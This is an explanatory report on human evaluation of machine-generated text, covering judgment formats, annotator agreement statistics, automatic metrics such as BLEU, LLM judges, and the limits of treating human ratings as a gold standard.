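# Human evaluation of generated text: why it is the gold standard and why it does not scale to general-purpose language models

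## How people evaluate generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge text that a computer has produced, such as a summary, a translation, an answer to a question, a story, or a turn in a conversation. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), the field that studies how computers produce such text, treat these judgments as the gold standard, meaning that they check other measures of quality against them. Human evaluation is expensive, and the expense grows with the number of things a system can do. A general-purpose large language model (LLM) will attempt any written request, and its developers change it often. According to a common argument, nobody can pay enough people to judge such a model on every kind of task, with enough judgments to rule out luck, each time it changes.

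Researchers need people to evaluate generated text because most requests for text have no single correct answer. In their encyclopedia article *Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) point out that two translations can share a meaning but differ in nearly every word, and that two summaries can both be right while stressing different things. In open conversation, several replies may be reasonable even if they differ in meaning, which researchers call the "one-to-many" problem.

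A small case from Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2023), in *How to do human evaluation*, shows the difficulty. The German sentence "Der Junge ging gestern mit seinem Hund spazieren" has the reference translation "The boy walked his dog yesterday". Suppose three systems produce these:

- A: The boy walked his pet yesterday.
- B: The boy ate his dog yesterday.
- C: Yesterday the boy took his dog for a walk.

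(A and B come from Schuff and colleagues; C was added for this report.) Anyone who reads German can see that C is fine, A is slightly loose and B is badly wrong, even though B differs from the reference by only one word and C differs from it almost everywhere.

### One study from start to finish

A company might want to know whether a new version of its program for summarising news articles is better than the old one. "Better" is too vague to measure, so the company has to choose a criterion, the particular quality that people will judge. Schuff and colleagues give the example of rating translations for intelligibility and fidelity. For the summaries, the company might choose overall preference.

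The researchers then choose the inputs, say 170 articles. This choice limits the scope of the result. If all 170 are sports reports, the result applies only to summaries of sports reports. Both versions summarise every article, and each article with its two summaries forms one item. The researchers hide which version produced which summary and shuffle the order.

They then write annotation guidelines that define the criterion and explain how to apply it. If the guidelines don't specify, for example, whether a short summary that leaves out a detail is better than a long one that keeps it, each annotator will decide individually.

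The people who judge the text are called annotators. They may be crowd workers hired through a website, trained raters, or experts in the subject. Suppose three annotators each read summaries of 170 articles from the old and new versions of a system and choose one summary per article, which makes 510 judgments. The researchers combine the three choices for each article, here by majority vote, and count how many articles each version wins. The new version might win on 95 articles and the old one on 75.

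Most researchers would not consider this 56% to 44% split enough to establish that one version is better. If the two versions were equally good and each article were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. The result does not show that the versions are equal either, since a study of this size may lack the statistical power to detect a modest difference.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. The papers that gave sample and annotator numbers used a median of 170 samples and three annotators. Only about half of all the papers reviewed included the guidelines, and 9% reported statistical metrics. Among the papers that described their annotators, half used experts in the subject, 31% used students, and 13% used the authors themselves.

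A larger study, *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), compared user interfaces that different methods generated in response to a query. It used 428 annotators, hired through the crowdwork site Prolific at $16 an hour. Three annotators saw each pair of interfaces and chose a winner or a tie on each of seven criteria and on overall quality, and the majority vote decided each result.

### The forms a judgment can take

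The company in the example asked for a choice between two texts, but it could have asked for another kind of judgment. Here is what a careful annotator might answer about the three translations under each of the common forms.

| Form | What the annotator does | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | Says whether the translation keeps the meaning | A yes, B no, C yes |
| Rating scale | Scores each translation from 1 to 5 | A 4, B 1, C 5 |
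| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | A beats B |
| Ranking | Puts all three in order | C, A, B |
| Marking errors | Highlights each error as minor or major | A: "pet", minor; B: "ate", major; C: none |
| Post-editing | Corrects the text | A: "pet" to "dog"; B: "ate" to "walked"; C: no change |

Yes/no questions are quick to answer, but two texts of different quality can get the same answers. A rating scale can separate them, but people use scales differently, so one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Researchers try to fix this by attaching a description to each part of the scale. For example, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that scores between 45% and 60% as one that conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision before use.

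Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of strict and lenient scorers, because an annotator only has to say which text is better. But it doesn't show how good either text is, since the winner may still be useless. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four systems to 45 for ten. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two models, therefore uses a statistical model to turn scattered votes into one ranking. Asking each annotator to rank several outputs at once yields more comparisons per reading, but it is rare. Mei and colleagues found it in 3% of papers, against 26% for yes/no judgments and 22% each for pairwise comparison and Likert scales (ratings on a few fixed steps, such as 1 to 5).

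People can also compare texts while scoring them. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score English–Japanese translations either one at a time or several side by side. When the translators saw three at once, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two translators' scores for the same passage fell from 20 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. They read the source once instead of three times, and spotting an error in one translation helped them look for it in the next.

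Marking errors gives the most detail because it shows where a text fails as well as how badly. It is the norm at WMT, the yearly evaluation campaign for machine translation, where two protocols dominate. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators give every error a category and a severity, and a formula computes the score from these (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced the other protocol, which drops the categories. Annotators mark the errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves, using the marks as a guide.

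The NLG researcher Ehud Reiter sees a wider move in this direction. In *NLG Evaluation* (2026), he argues that rating scales worked tolerably well when systems wrote clumsy sentences. Text from current models is almost always fluent, so the remaining faults are inaccuracies, omissions and text that doesn't suit the situation. A crowd worker who skims a fluent paragraph and rates it 4 will probably miss these faults. Someone who knows the subject and has to mark each fault is more likely to find them.

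Post-editing measures quality by how much work a person needs to do to correct a text. In the example, A and B each need one changed word, so counting edits would score a loose synonym the same as wrongly saying the dog is dead. Time is arguably a better measure, because it includes the effort of deciding whether to change anything, which a count of edits leaves out. Vadehra and Saunders (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, timed people as they corrected the output of grammar-correction tools, and found that deciding whether a sentence needed correction at all was among the things that most affected the time.

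### The same texts under six methods

If the forms record different things, they might also produce different winners. Popp, Keck and colleagues tested this at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* They chose four models from the top, middle and bottom of a public leaderboard in March 2024: GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base. Each model used a short passage from the institute's internal website to answer the same question 20 times: why do people conduct listening tests? The researchers kept one good and one bad answer from each model, eight texts in total.

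Twenty people then judged the eight texts for honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower criteria, such as correctness and fluency. Each person used one of four methods, with five people per method: rating the text from 1 to 5, answering yes or no on whether it met the criterion, comparing all 28 pairs of texts, or best–worst scaling, which means picking the best and worst of four texts. Everyone also gave spoken and written comments, the fifth and sixth methods, which produce no ranking. The totals below combine each model's good and bad text.

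| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating (mean, 1 to 5) | GPT-4, 3.94 | Llama 2, 2.89 | Luminous, 2.81 | Mistral, 2.72 |
| Yes/no (number of yes answers) | GPT-4, 77 | Llama 2, 53 | Luminous, 51 | Mistral, 46 |
| Pairwise (number of wins) | GPT-4, 333 | Luminous, 249 | Llama 2, 226 | Mistral, 215 |
| Best–worst (times best minus times worst) | GPT-4, 44 | Mistral, −6 | Llama 2, −15 | Luminous, −23 |

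GPT-4 comes first under every method, but the order of the other three models changes. (Popp and colleagues write that Mistral was always last, but their own scores put it second under best–worst scaling.) There is little evidence that the method causes these changes. Only 0.17 points separate the three models on the rating scale, and a different group of five people used each method, so the changes could come from the people as easily as from the method. The researchers say the study is too small for comparing models, but it does show that only the large gap held through three changes of method.

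GPT-4's first place depended more on which outputs people saw than on which method they used to judge them. If only the good text from each model is counted, GPT-4 falls to last place under three of the four methods and to third under yes/no judgments. It won overall because its bad answer was still a proper answer, whereas the bad answer from Luminous consisted of a colon and the letters A to E.

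Pairwise comparison also took longer than rating, averaging 61 minutes against 26, and three of the five people who did it found it tedious or exhausting. Interviews showed that 45% of participants had trouble deciding whether a text written by a program was "honest", because to them honesty implied something about the writer's intentions. Scores alone would not have revealed this problem.

### Judging a text and measuring its effect

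In all these methods, people say what they think of a text. Another approach is to observe what people do with the text. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) use the traditional terms intrinsic evaluation, which assesses a text by itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people performing a task.

Reiter's *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* gives two examples of the second kind. In a project called Babytalk, researchers showed doctors summaries of patient data, some written by a computer and some by a person, asked them to decide on treatment, and checked whether their decisions were right. In the other, Reiter's group ran a randomised controlled trial of a system that wrote texts to help people stop smoking, and found that the system did not work.

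The two kinds of evaluation can give very different results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written medical scenarios to three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the same scenarios, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and people without one did better.

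The transcripts show that many people left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, people often didn't include it in their final answer. A panel of doctors grading the models' answers to the full scenarios would not have seen either problem.

Studies of how generated text affects its users are rare because they take a great deal of time and money, and because a system that people will use for real has to be safe before the study begins. In an informal count, Gehrmann and colleagues found that 90% or more of recent papers rely on intrinsic evaluation. So in practice, "human evaluation" nearly always means people's opinions of a text.

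### Scores without people

An automatic metric is a score that a computer calculates without asking people to judge the text. Most older metrics measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. BLEU, the best known, counts shared words and short sequences of words. Translations A and B each share five of their six words and three of their five adjacent word pairs with the reference, so they get the same score. C gets a lower score, even though it is the best of the three translations.

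An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare outputs in place of a person. It needs no reference text and can follow much the same guidelines as a human annotator, but how well it matches people's judgments varies by task. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 conference papers in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. Of those from 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluators.

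## Why human judgment is treated as the gold standard

Researchers still check LLM judges against people. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* that human evaluation "remains the gold standard" for assessing a system's overall quality. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* that human evaluation is "always needed".

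Researchers have three quite different reasons for saying this, and they often run them together:

- Definition: for some criteria, people's response is what the word refers to. A text is readable if readers find it easy to read.
- Sensitivity: people notice faults that a metric misses, and recognise good texts that a metric marks down.
- Convention: researchers validate metrics by comparing them with human scores, so they can't then use the metrics to grade the human scores.

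How far each reason holds depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Does people's response define it? | Do people notice more than a word-overlap metric? | Is agreement with people a fair test of a metric? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | Yes | Yes, but they may prefer a text because they missed a fault | Yes |
| Fluency | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Factual truth | No | Only if they know the facts or look them up | Only where the people are right |
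| Correctness of a proof | No | Only if they can follow the proof | Only where the people are right |

### When people's response is the thing to measure

Human judgment is easiest to justify as the gold standard when researchers are measuring preference. If most readers prefer one summary to another, that summary is the preferred one, and no other measurement could prove them wrong. Researchers only have to specify whose preference they mean.

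The case for human judgment is nearly as simple for fluency. One reader can misjudge fluency through haste or a poor grasp of the language, but it would be odd to call a text fluent if every competent reader stumbles over it. For helpfulness, the case depends on the researcher's definition. Users are the authority if a helpful answer is one they find helpful, but they can be wrong if it is one that leads them to make better decisions, so someone then has to check those decisions.

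People can be wrong about whether a sentence is true. Many would accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If all three annotators in a study accept it, they agree perfectly but are all mistaken, because the capital is Canberra.

A mathematical proof is correct if each step follows from what came before, and a gap makes it incorrect even if nobody notices. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Today a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the program is a better standard than human judgment for checking the steps.

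Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*. For what they call correctness criteria, such as spelling, a perfect output has no errors, and an evaluator can count the errors in any given text. For goodness criteria, such as how human a text seems, it is normally impossible to say in general what a perfect output would be. People's overall impressions can reasonably settle questions of goodness, but on questions of correctness their judgment is only evidence of whether the text contains errors, and researchers need a separate reason to trust it.

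### What people notice and metrics miss

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues compared 21 metrics with people's ratings of 2,460 short texts about restaurants and hotels. The systems generated each text from a few facts. Three crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

One system had to express the facts that a hotel is called the Donatello and has internet access. It produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and crowd workers gave the sentence the top score of 6. Word-overlap metrics gave it an average of 1.4 on the same scale because it shares few words with the closest reference text, "the donatello has internet". Another system produced a sentence about a riverside restaurant that ended "called located at the riverside and at is". People gave that sentence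 a 1, but the metrics gave it 2.4, a higher score than they gave the good sentence about the hotel.

The overall results were hardly better. Researchers usually measure how well a metric matches people's ratings by correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. No metric reached even a moderate correlation with people's ratings of single texts. The highest positive correlation, 0.33, came from counting words, and only for one system on one dataset. When two systems expressed the same facts, the metrics correctly predicted which text people would rate higher, or that they would rate both the same, 31% to 50% of the time. Random scores were right 25% to 45% of the time.

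The human ratings also had limits. The crowd workers agreed only moderately with one another, and they gave a 1 both to an output that repeated "i but" over and over and to the riverside sentence, which at least contained some of the right facts.

The metrics did best on bad texts. Among texts that people rated as uninformative, the correlations rose to between 0.3 and 0.5, while for the rest they barely reached 0.2. So even a crude metric can help find very bad texts. But at most 7% of the texts got low ratings, and people were better than the metrics at telling good texts from mediocre ones.

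Word-overlap metrics are weak, and a better metric could detect as much as people do. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which LLM judges reportedly matched crowd workers on some tasks. These results weaken the argument that people notice differences that metrics miss, but they don't affect the argument that readers' preferences define quality. A program that predicted those preferences perfectly would still be right only because readers had them. Preferences don't determine whether a fact or a proof is correct, so the case for asking people about these depends entirely on how much they notice, and a person who doesn't know the subject may notice very little.

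### How people became the yardstick for metrics

Researchers judge BLEU by how well it agrees with human ratings. Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed the metric in 2002 as a cheap stand-in for human scores, so that developers of translation systems could quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares it to what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint. A trial of an AIDS drug might measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, because it takes much longer to find out whether the drug extends their lives. The blood test is worth using only if other studies show that it predicts survival. Similarly, BLEU is worth using only if it predicts how useful texts are or how satisfied people are with them. To test this, researchers score several systems' outputs with BLEU, have people judge the same outputs, and calculate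 the correlation.

Reiter gathered 284 such correlations from 34 papers. He counted 0.85 or more as high and 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, following the standards of a German institute that assesses medical treatments. When researchers compared whole translation systems, most of the correlations were medium or high. The correlations were poor for individual translations. For other kinds of NLG, they were poor for both whole systems and individual texts.

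A metric can misjudge single texts and still rank whole systems sensibly, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low partly cancel out over hundreds of texts. But these errors only cancel if they are unrelated to which system wrote the text. A metric that gives low scores to paraphrases will also give low scores to a system that paraphrases a lot, however many texts researchers add.

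BLEU's agreement with human judgment varied widely even for whole translation systems. In the yearly WMT campaign, its correlation with human rankings of English–German systems on news text was −0.43 in 2009, 0.22 in 2012 and 0.83 in 2013. A change in the systems, the texts or the way people did the ranking could have caused this. By convention, though, researchers treat the correlation as a measure of BLEU's quality alone. As Gehrmann and colleagues point out, researchers who conclude that they can't trust metrics and therefore need human evaluation have already assumed that the human scores are the ground truth.

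Judging metrics by their agreement with people does little harm when measuring preference, since a metric that disagrees with people about what they prefer is wrong. For facts, it can reward the wrong metric. Suppose annotators label 100 claims as true or false and get 10 wrong. A metric that labels every claim correctly will agree with the annotators on 90, while one that copies their mistakes will agree on all 100 and look better. Something like this can happen in machine translation, where Gehrmann and colleagues report that some metrics match careful expert judgments better than crowd workers do.

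Gatt and Krahmer, in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), doubt that human judgments and metrics should be expected to correlate at all. Metrics assess the system's output, while people often respond to how the text reads. On this view, a weak correlation doesn't by itself discredit either, since the two may measure different things.

Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of what people ultimately want from a text. Only one of the papers in Reiter's review compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers looked at the effect on real users. In nearly all of them, BLEU was therefore a proxy for ratings or rankings, which were themselves a proxy for usefulness. Reiter suspects that medical researchers would not accept such validation studies. He suggests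 that companies could help by publishing how BLEU compares with their own A/B tests, in which different users of a service get different systems.

These findings did little to change practice. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), BLEU stayed as popular as ever, even though researchers proposed at least 36 new metrics from 2015 on, compared with only about 10 in use between 2002 and 2014. Many researchers also omit the correlations with human judgments that are supposed to justify a metric. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) list this omission among the significant shortcomings they found in how researchers use metrics.

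### The objection that human evaluation has no standard form

When researchers grade metrics against human scores, it matters what those scores measure, which is often unclear. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found no standard way of doing a human evaluation. Fluency was the most common criterion, with 13 uses, and 25 criteria appeared once each. Of the papers with a human evaluation, 12.5% reported how well the annotators agreed. Their longer survey, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), again found little agreement about method. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, it found that only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis and 13% stated a hypothesis.

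Some of this variety is reasonable, because different tasks need different criteria. A weather report has to be accurate, but coherence would be the wrong criterion for PARRY, a chatbot from the early 1970s that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia.

For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 years of papers from the main NLG conferences and found 165 with a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. When the researchers tried to work out what each evaluation had really measured, they ended up with 71 distinct criteria.

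| What the 478 evaluations left out | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question put to annotators | 311 | 65% |
| A definition of the criterion | 279 | 58% |
| The name of the criterion | 98 | 21% |

Papers used "fluency" alone with 15 different meanings. Some meant grammar, some readability, some how human the text seemed, and many meant a mixture. Belz and colleagues give a newer example from three papers published in 2020. One asked annotators to judge fluency without defining it, the second defined it as being grammatical, and the third also required correct logic. "My brother is an only child" is fluent under the second paper's definition but not under the third's.

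Howcroft and colleagues also had trouble agreeing with each other. In one test, nine of them separately labelled ten papers. Their agreement on which criteria the papers had evaluated was 0.12, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The scheme was demanding, since a person could match one name in a paper to several criteria. Still, these were specialists with written guidelines, and even in the final round they needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper.

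One objection to treating human judgment as the gold standard is that human evaluation is too loosely defined to be a standard. If one study uses "fluency" to mean grammar and another uses it to mean readability, a metric could match human ratings in the first study but not in the second, and neither result would show whether the metric measures fluency. This also weakens the argument that human judgment is the standard by definition, because readers may decide what is fluent, but only after someone has settled what to ask them.

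The objection matters less for comparisons within a single study. If the same annotators answer the same question about two systems, the winner did better on that question, even if the researchers gave the question a misleading name. The naming becomes a problem when someone pools results from several studies, or reports that a system "improves fluency" without saying what the annotators were asked to judge.

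The objection does not favour metrics either, because they too must be checked against something. Reiter (2021) describes a PhD student who evaluated a system only with metrics and doubted that asking random crowd workers to rate readability and accuracy was any more meaningful. Reiter had a lot of sympathy with this view, although he thought that even a weak human evaluation would often tell the student more. He argued that researchers should treat cheap human studies as they treat metrics, and use them only if their results correlate well with those of high-quality human studies. He also complained that many researchers used to see little difference between a clinical trial with 2,500 subjects and 50 crowd workers rating texts from 1 to 5.

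This reply changes the gold standard from asking some people to running a careful study with suitable people in a realistic setting. Reiter expects a good study to take several weeks and tens of hours of participants' time, and a very good one several months and perhaps hundreds of hours. Gehrmann and colleagues also want better human studies alongside metrics, and they describe one in which annotators checked the accuracy of computer-written texts under a detailed protocol. The annotators agreed well with one another and found kinds of error that the metrics could not detect. Checking each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

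Belz and colleagues have also made it easier to say what a study measures. Their catalogue, based on 933 evaluations, names and defines 114 criteria and gives example questions for annotators. Researchers who use it can settle what "fluency" means in a new study. So the objection has a reasonable answer, but that answer makes human evaluation slower and more expensive, which is a problem for anyone testing a model on many kinds of task.

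### What "gold" can mean

The most defensible meaning of "gold" is an unbiased estimate of a specified human judgment. To specify the judgment, researchers have to say who is judging, which texts they are judging, and what question they are answering. For example, a newspaper might want to know how often its readers would choose summaries from a new version of its summarization system over those from the old version.

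Suppose that if every reader compared the two summaries of every article, they would choose the new one 56% of the time. A study of a few hundred choices might give 52%, and another 60%. If the researchers pick the readers and the articles at random, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that the results of many such studies would average out at 56%. A metric might score the new summary higher on 48% of the articles in study after study. It would be more consistent than the people, but adding more articles would not bring its result closer to 56%.

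Even an unbiased human study can be inaccurate. With only 20 articles, its estimate could easily be further off than the metric's. Human studies can also be biased, for example if the annotators are students and the readers are pensioners, or if the annotators skim and the readers don't. A larger sample won't correct this bias, because it only measures the annotators' opinions more precisely.

Such an estimate is enough for preference, and for fluency once the researchers have defined it, but not for factual accuracy. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen readers accept the sentence about Sydney, the study has estimated how many readers the sentence would mislead. A developer might well want to know that, but it doesn't measure the share of a model's claims that are true. To estimate that share, researchers also have to show that their annotators get the facts right, for example by mixing in claims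 they already know to be true or false and counting the mistakes.

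## How annotators differ, and how they err together

Researchers usually have several people judge each text, because any one person can misread it or click the wrong button. These accidents matter less with more annotators. But people also disagree because they want different things from a text, and sometimes they all make the same mistake. Hiring more annotators won't remove either problem.

### Why people disagree about the same text

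Annotators can disagree because of carelessness, unclear instructions, lack of expertise, or real differences of taste or values. The first three appear in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 linguistics students decided whether sentences from TED talks expressed an evaluation and, if so, what kind. One student found no evaluation in "And I remember we got really badly lost", and the researchers suspect tiredness or a lapse of attention. Two students read "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do" differently, one as criticism of a person and the other as a comment on the miss. The guidelines hadn't said whether to label what a speaker states or what a speaker implies. The researchers attribute other disagreements to limited English, though students with near-native English disagreed too.

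Annotators who are careful, well instructed and competent still differ in taste and values. They may disagree about whether a summary should be short or complete, or about what is offensive. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated.

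If researchers hire 300 annotators instead of three to compare two answers to a medical question, the effect depends on why the annotators disagree.

| Cause | Example | Result with 300 annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Some click without reading | The attentive majority wins, by a smaller margin |
| Unclear instructions | Some take "better" to mean clearer, others safer | A stable mixture of answers to two questions |
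| Lack of expertise | Nobody knows the right dose | Random guesses cancel, common misconceptions don't |
| Taste or values | Some want a short answer, others a full one | A good estimate of how many want each |

Even carelessness doesn't average out completely. If attentive people prefer one answer by 60% to 40%, and a fifth of the annotators click at random, the result will settle at 58% to 42%. This does little harm, since the same answer wins. Random clicking does more harm when annotators look for something rare. If 5% of texts contain an error and a fifth of the annotators click at random, annotators will report an error in 14% of their judgments. A majority vote on each text removes most of this distortion if enough people judge each text.

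On matters of taste, a majority vote hides how much readers disagree. Suppose that for every article, 60% of readers prefer the shorter summary. If a large panel votes on each of 170 articles, the shorter summary will win nearly every time, so the study will seem to show that almost everyone prefers short summaries. Counting the individual votes would give the right figure of 60%. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work on how majority voting can erase differences between annotators, and argues that disagreements between experts deserve the same care.

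People are also inconsistent with themselves. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same thing again after a short interval. It also cites studies in which people's ratings were steadier for things they considered very good or very bad.

### Cohen's kappa

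Two annotators can agree often for an uninteresting reason. If nearly all the texts in a study are factual, two people who mark almost everything as factual without reading it will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

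Suppose two annotators check the same 100 texts. Each calls 90 of them factual, and they agree on 80.

| | B: factual | B: not factual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: factual | 80 | 10 |
| A: not factual | 10 | 0 |

If each annotator had picked 90 of the 100 texts at random to call factual, the chance of both calling a given text factual would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of both calling it not factual would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

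The score is negative despite 80% agreement because the two annotators never reported errors in the same text. Each reported errors in ten texts, and if they had chosen those texts at random, about one would have appeared on both lists. Their annotations therefore give almost no information about which texts contain errors.

If each annotator had instead called half the texts factual, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. So a raw agreement percentage means little unless the researchers also report how common each answer was.

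The same thing happens in real studies. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, separately classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same guidelines. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two annotators. They agreed 88% of the time on whether texts were about fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. For commercial issues they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37 because they rarely found any. With so few positive cases, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot.

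Different corrections for chance can give very different results. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.76 for the 100 texts above. If a paper reports "agreement of 0.76" without naming the statistic, readers can't tell whether the two annotators ever found the same error.

Low agreement means that the answer depends heavily on who judges the text. Any of the four causes could be responsible, and the combined result can still be useful. Suppose half the texts contain an error, and each annotator is right about each text 60% of the time, independently of the others. Two such annotators would agree on only 52% of texts, for a kappa of 0.04, but the majority vote of 101 of them would be correct on about 98% of texts.

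High agreement doesn't prove that annotators are right, either. In the TED study, the students' agreement about which sentences were evaluative was among the highest for talks on entertainment, but when the researchers added a trained linguist's labels, agreement on those talks was among the lowest.

### Which texts divide people

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide a large set of recent judgments called UPHELD. They hired professional writers to compose conversations, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. At each turn, language models wrote their own next reply. Five annotators compared each model's reply with the writer's, without knowing who or what had written either. The annotators scored how well the two matched in content and in style, and whether the model's reply continued the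 conversation reasonably.

All five annotators gave the same score on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. But full agreement among five people is hard to reach. If each annotator independently gave the most common score 76% of the time, all five would give it on only about 25% of items.

Some of the disagreement was probably about taste. In one conversation about buying a vehicle, a model replied with six questions about towing, passengers, fuel, budget and so on, and one annotator marked the reply as unreasonable. The guidelines allowed a low mark for excessive wordiness but didn't specify how many questions were too many, and another customer might have welcomed all six.

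LLM judges also did worse on the items that divided people. A judge that answered yes or no matched the annotators' most common score on 93% of the items where all five agreed, 80% where three or four agreed, and about 76% where only two did.

Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave their 14 classification tasks to 13 language models. In the seven tasks on which the three researchers agreed most, two random models would disagree about 8% of the time on texts that the researchers had classified unanimously, and about 25% of the time on texts that had split the researchers. The figures for the other seven tasks were nearly the same. The 165 crowd workers who classified some of the texts also disagreed more on those that had split the researchers.

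The simplest explanation is that some texts are hard for anyone to classify under the given guidelines. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned to interpret text in the same ways, and their agreement with people doesn't show that either is right. Nakamura and colleagues found that unclear instructions were part of the problem. When they rewrote the guidelines for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had already seen the texts and had written the guidelines themselves, which may explain some of the improvement. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed better with the researchers under the new guidelines.

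Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports almost perfect agreement among nine people who scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. Tiwari also gives a reliability of 0.996, which describes the average of all nine people's scores. The corresponding figure for one person is about 0.97.

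The task probably explains much of the contrast with UPHELD. Tiwari's answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and half of them were at most 77 characters long. Many of the questions, including those on facts and mathematics, had a right answer. People can quickly see whether such a model got a sum right, so there is little room for taste.

Correlations also rise when the texts vary widely in quality. Suppose each annotator's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of the texts has a standard deviation of 30 points, two annotators' scores will correlate at 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9. If the quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though the annotators are just as careful. UPHELD fits this explanation, since its annotators agreed most about the random replies and the rewordings of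 the writer's own reply, both of which the researchers had included as checks.

Even so, 0.967 is surprisingly high, because a fifth of Tiwari's questions tested writing, where people's tastes usually differ. It is hard to explain fully because Tiwari doesn't say who the nine annotators were. The result does suggest that researchers can't assume a level of agreement for human evaluation in general. Three annotators may be plenty to judge a general-purpose model's arithmetic but far too few to judge its stories.

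### Mistakes that annotators share

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement from systematic disagreement, which comes from lasting causes such as ambiguous guidelines or an annotator's stable biases. But a bias that every annotator shares causes no disagreement, so kappa can't detect it.

Adding annotators doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each annotator's score is the correct score plus a shared bias *b* and personal noise with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of *n* annotators then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*, and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If *b* is 10 points and *s* is 15, the typical error is about 13 points with three annotators and 10.4 with 30, and it never falls below 10 however many are added.

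As with metrics, such a bias spoils a comparison only when one system benefits from it more than the other.

Confident writing can cause this kind of bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied it in two experiments in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. In the first, four language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers checked 900 outputs, including some reference texts, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Other crowd workers rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

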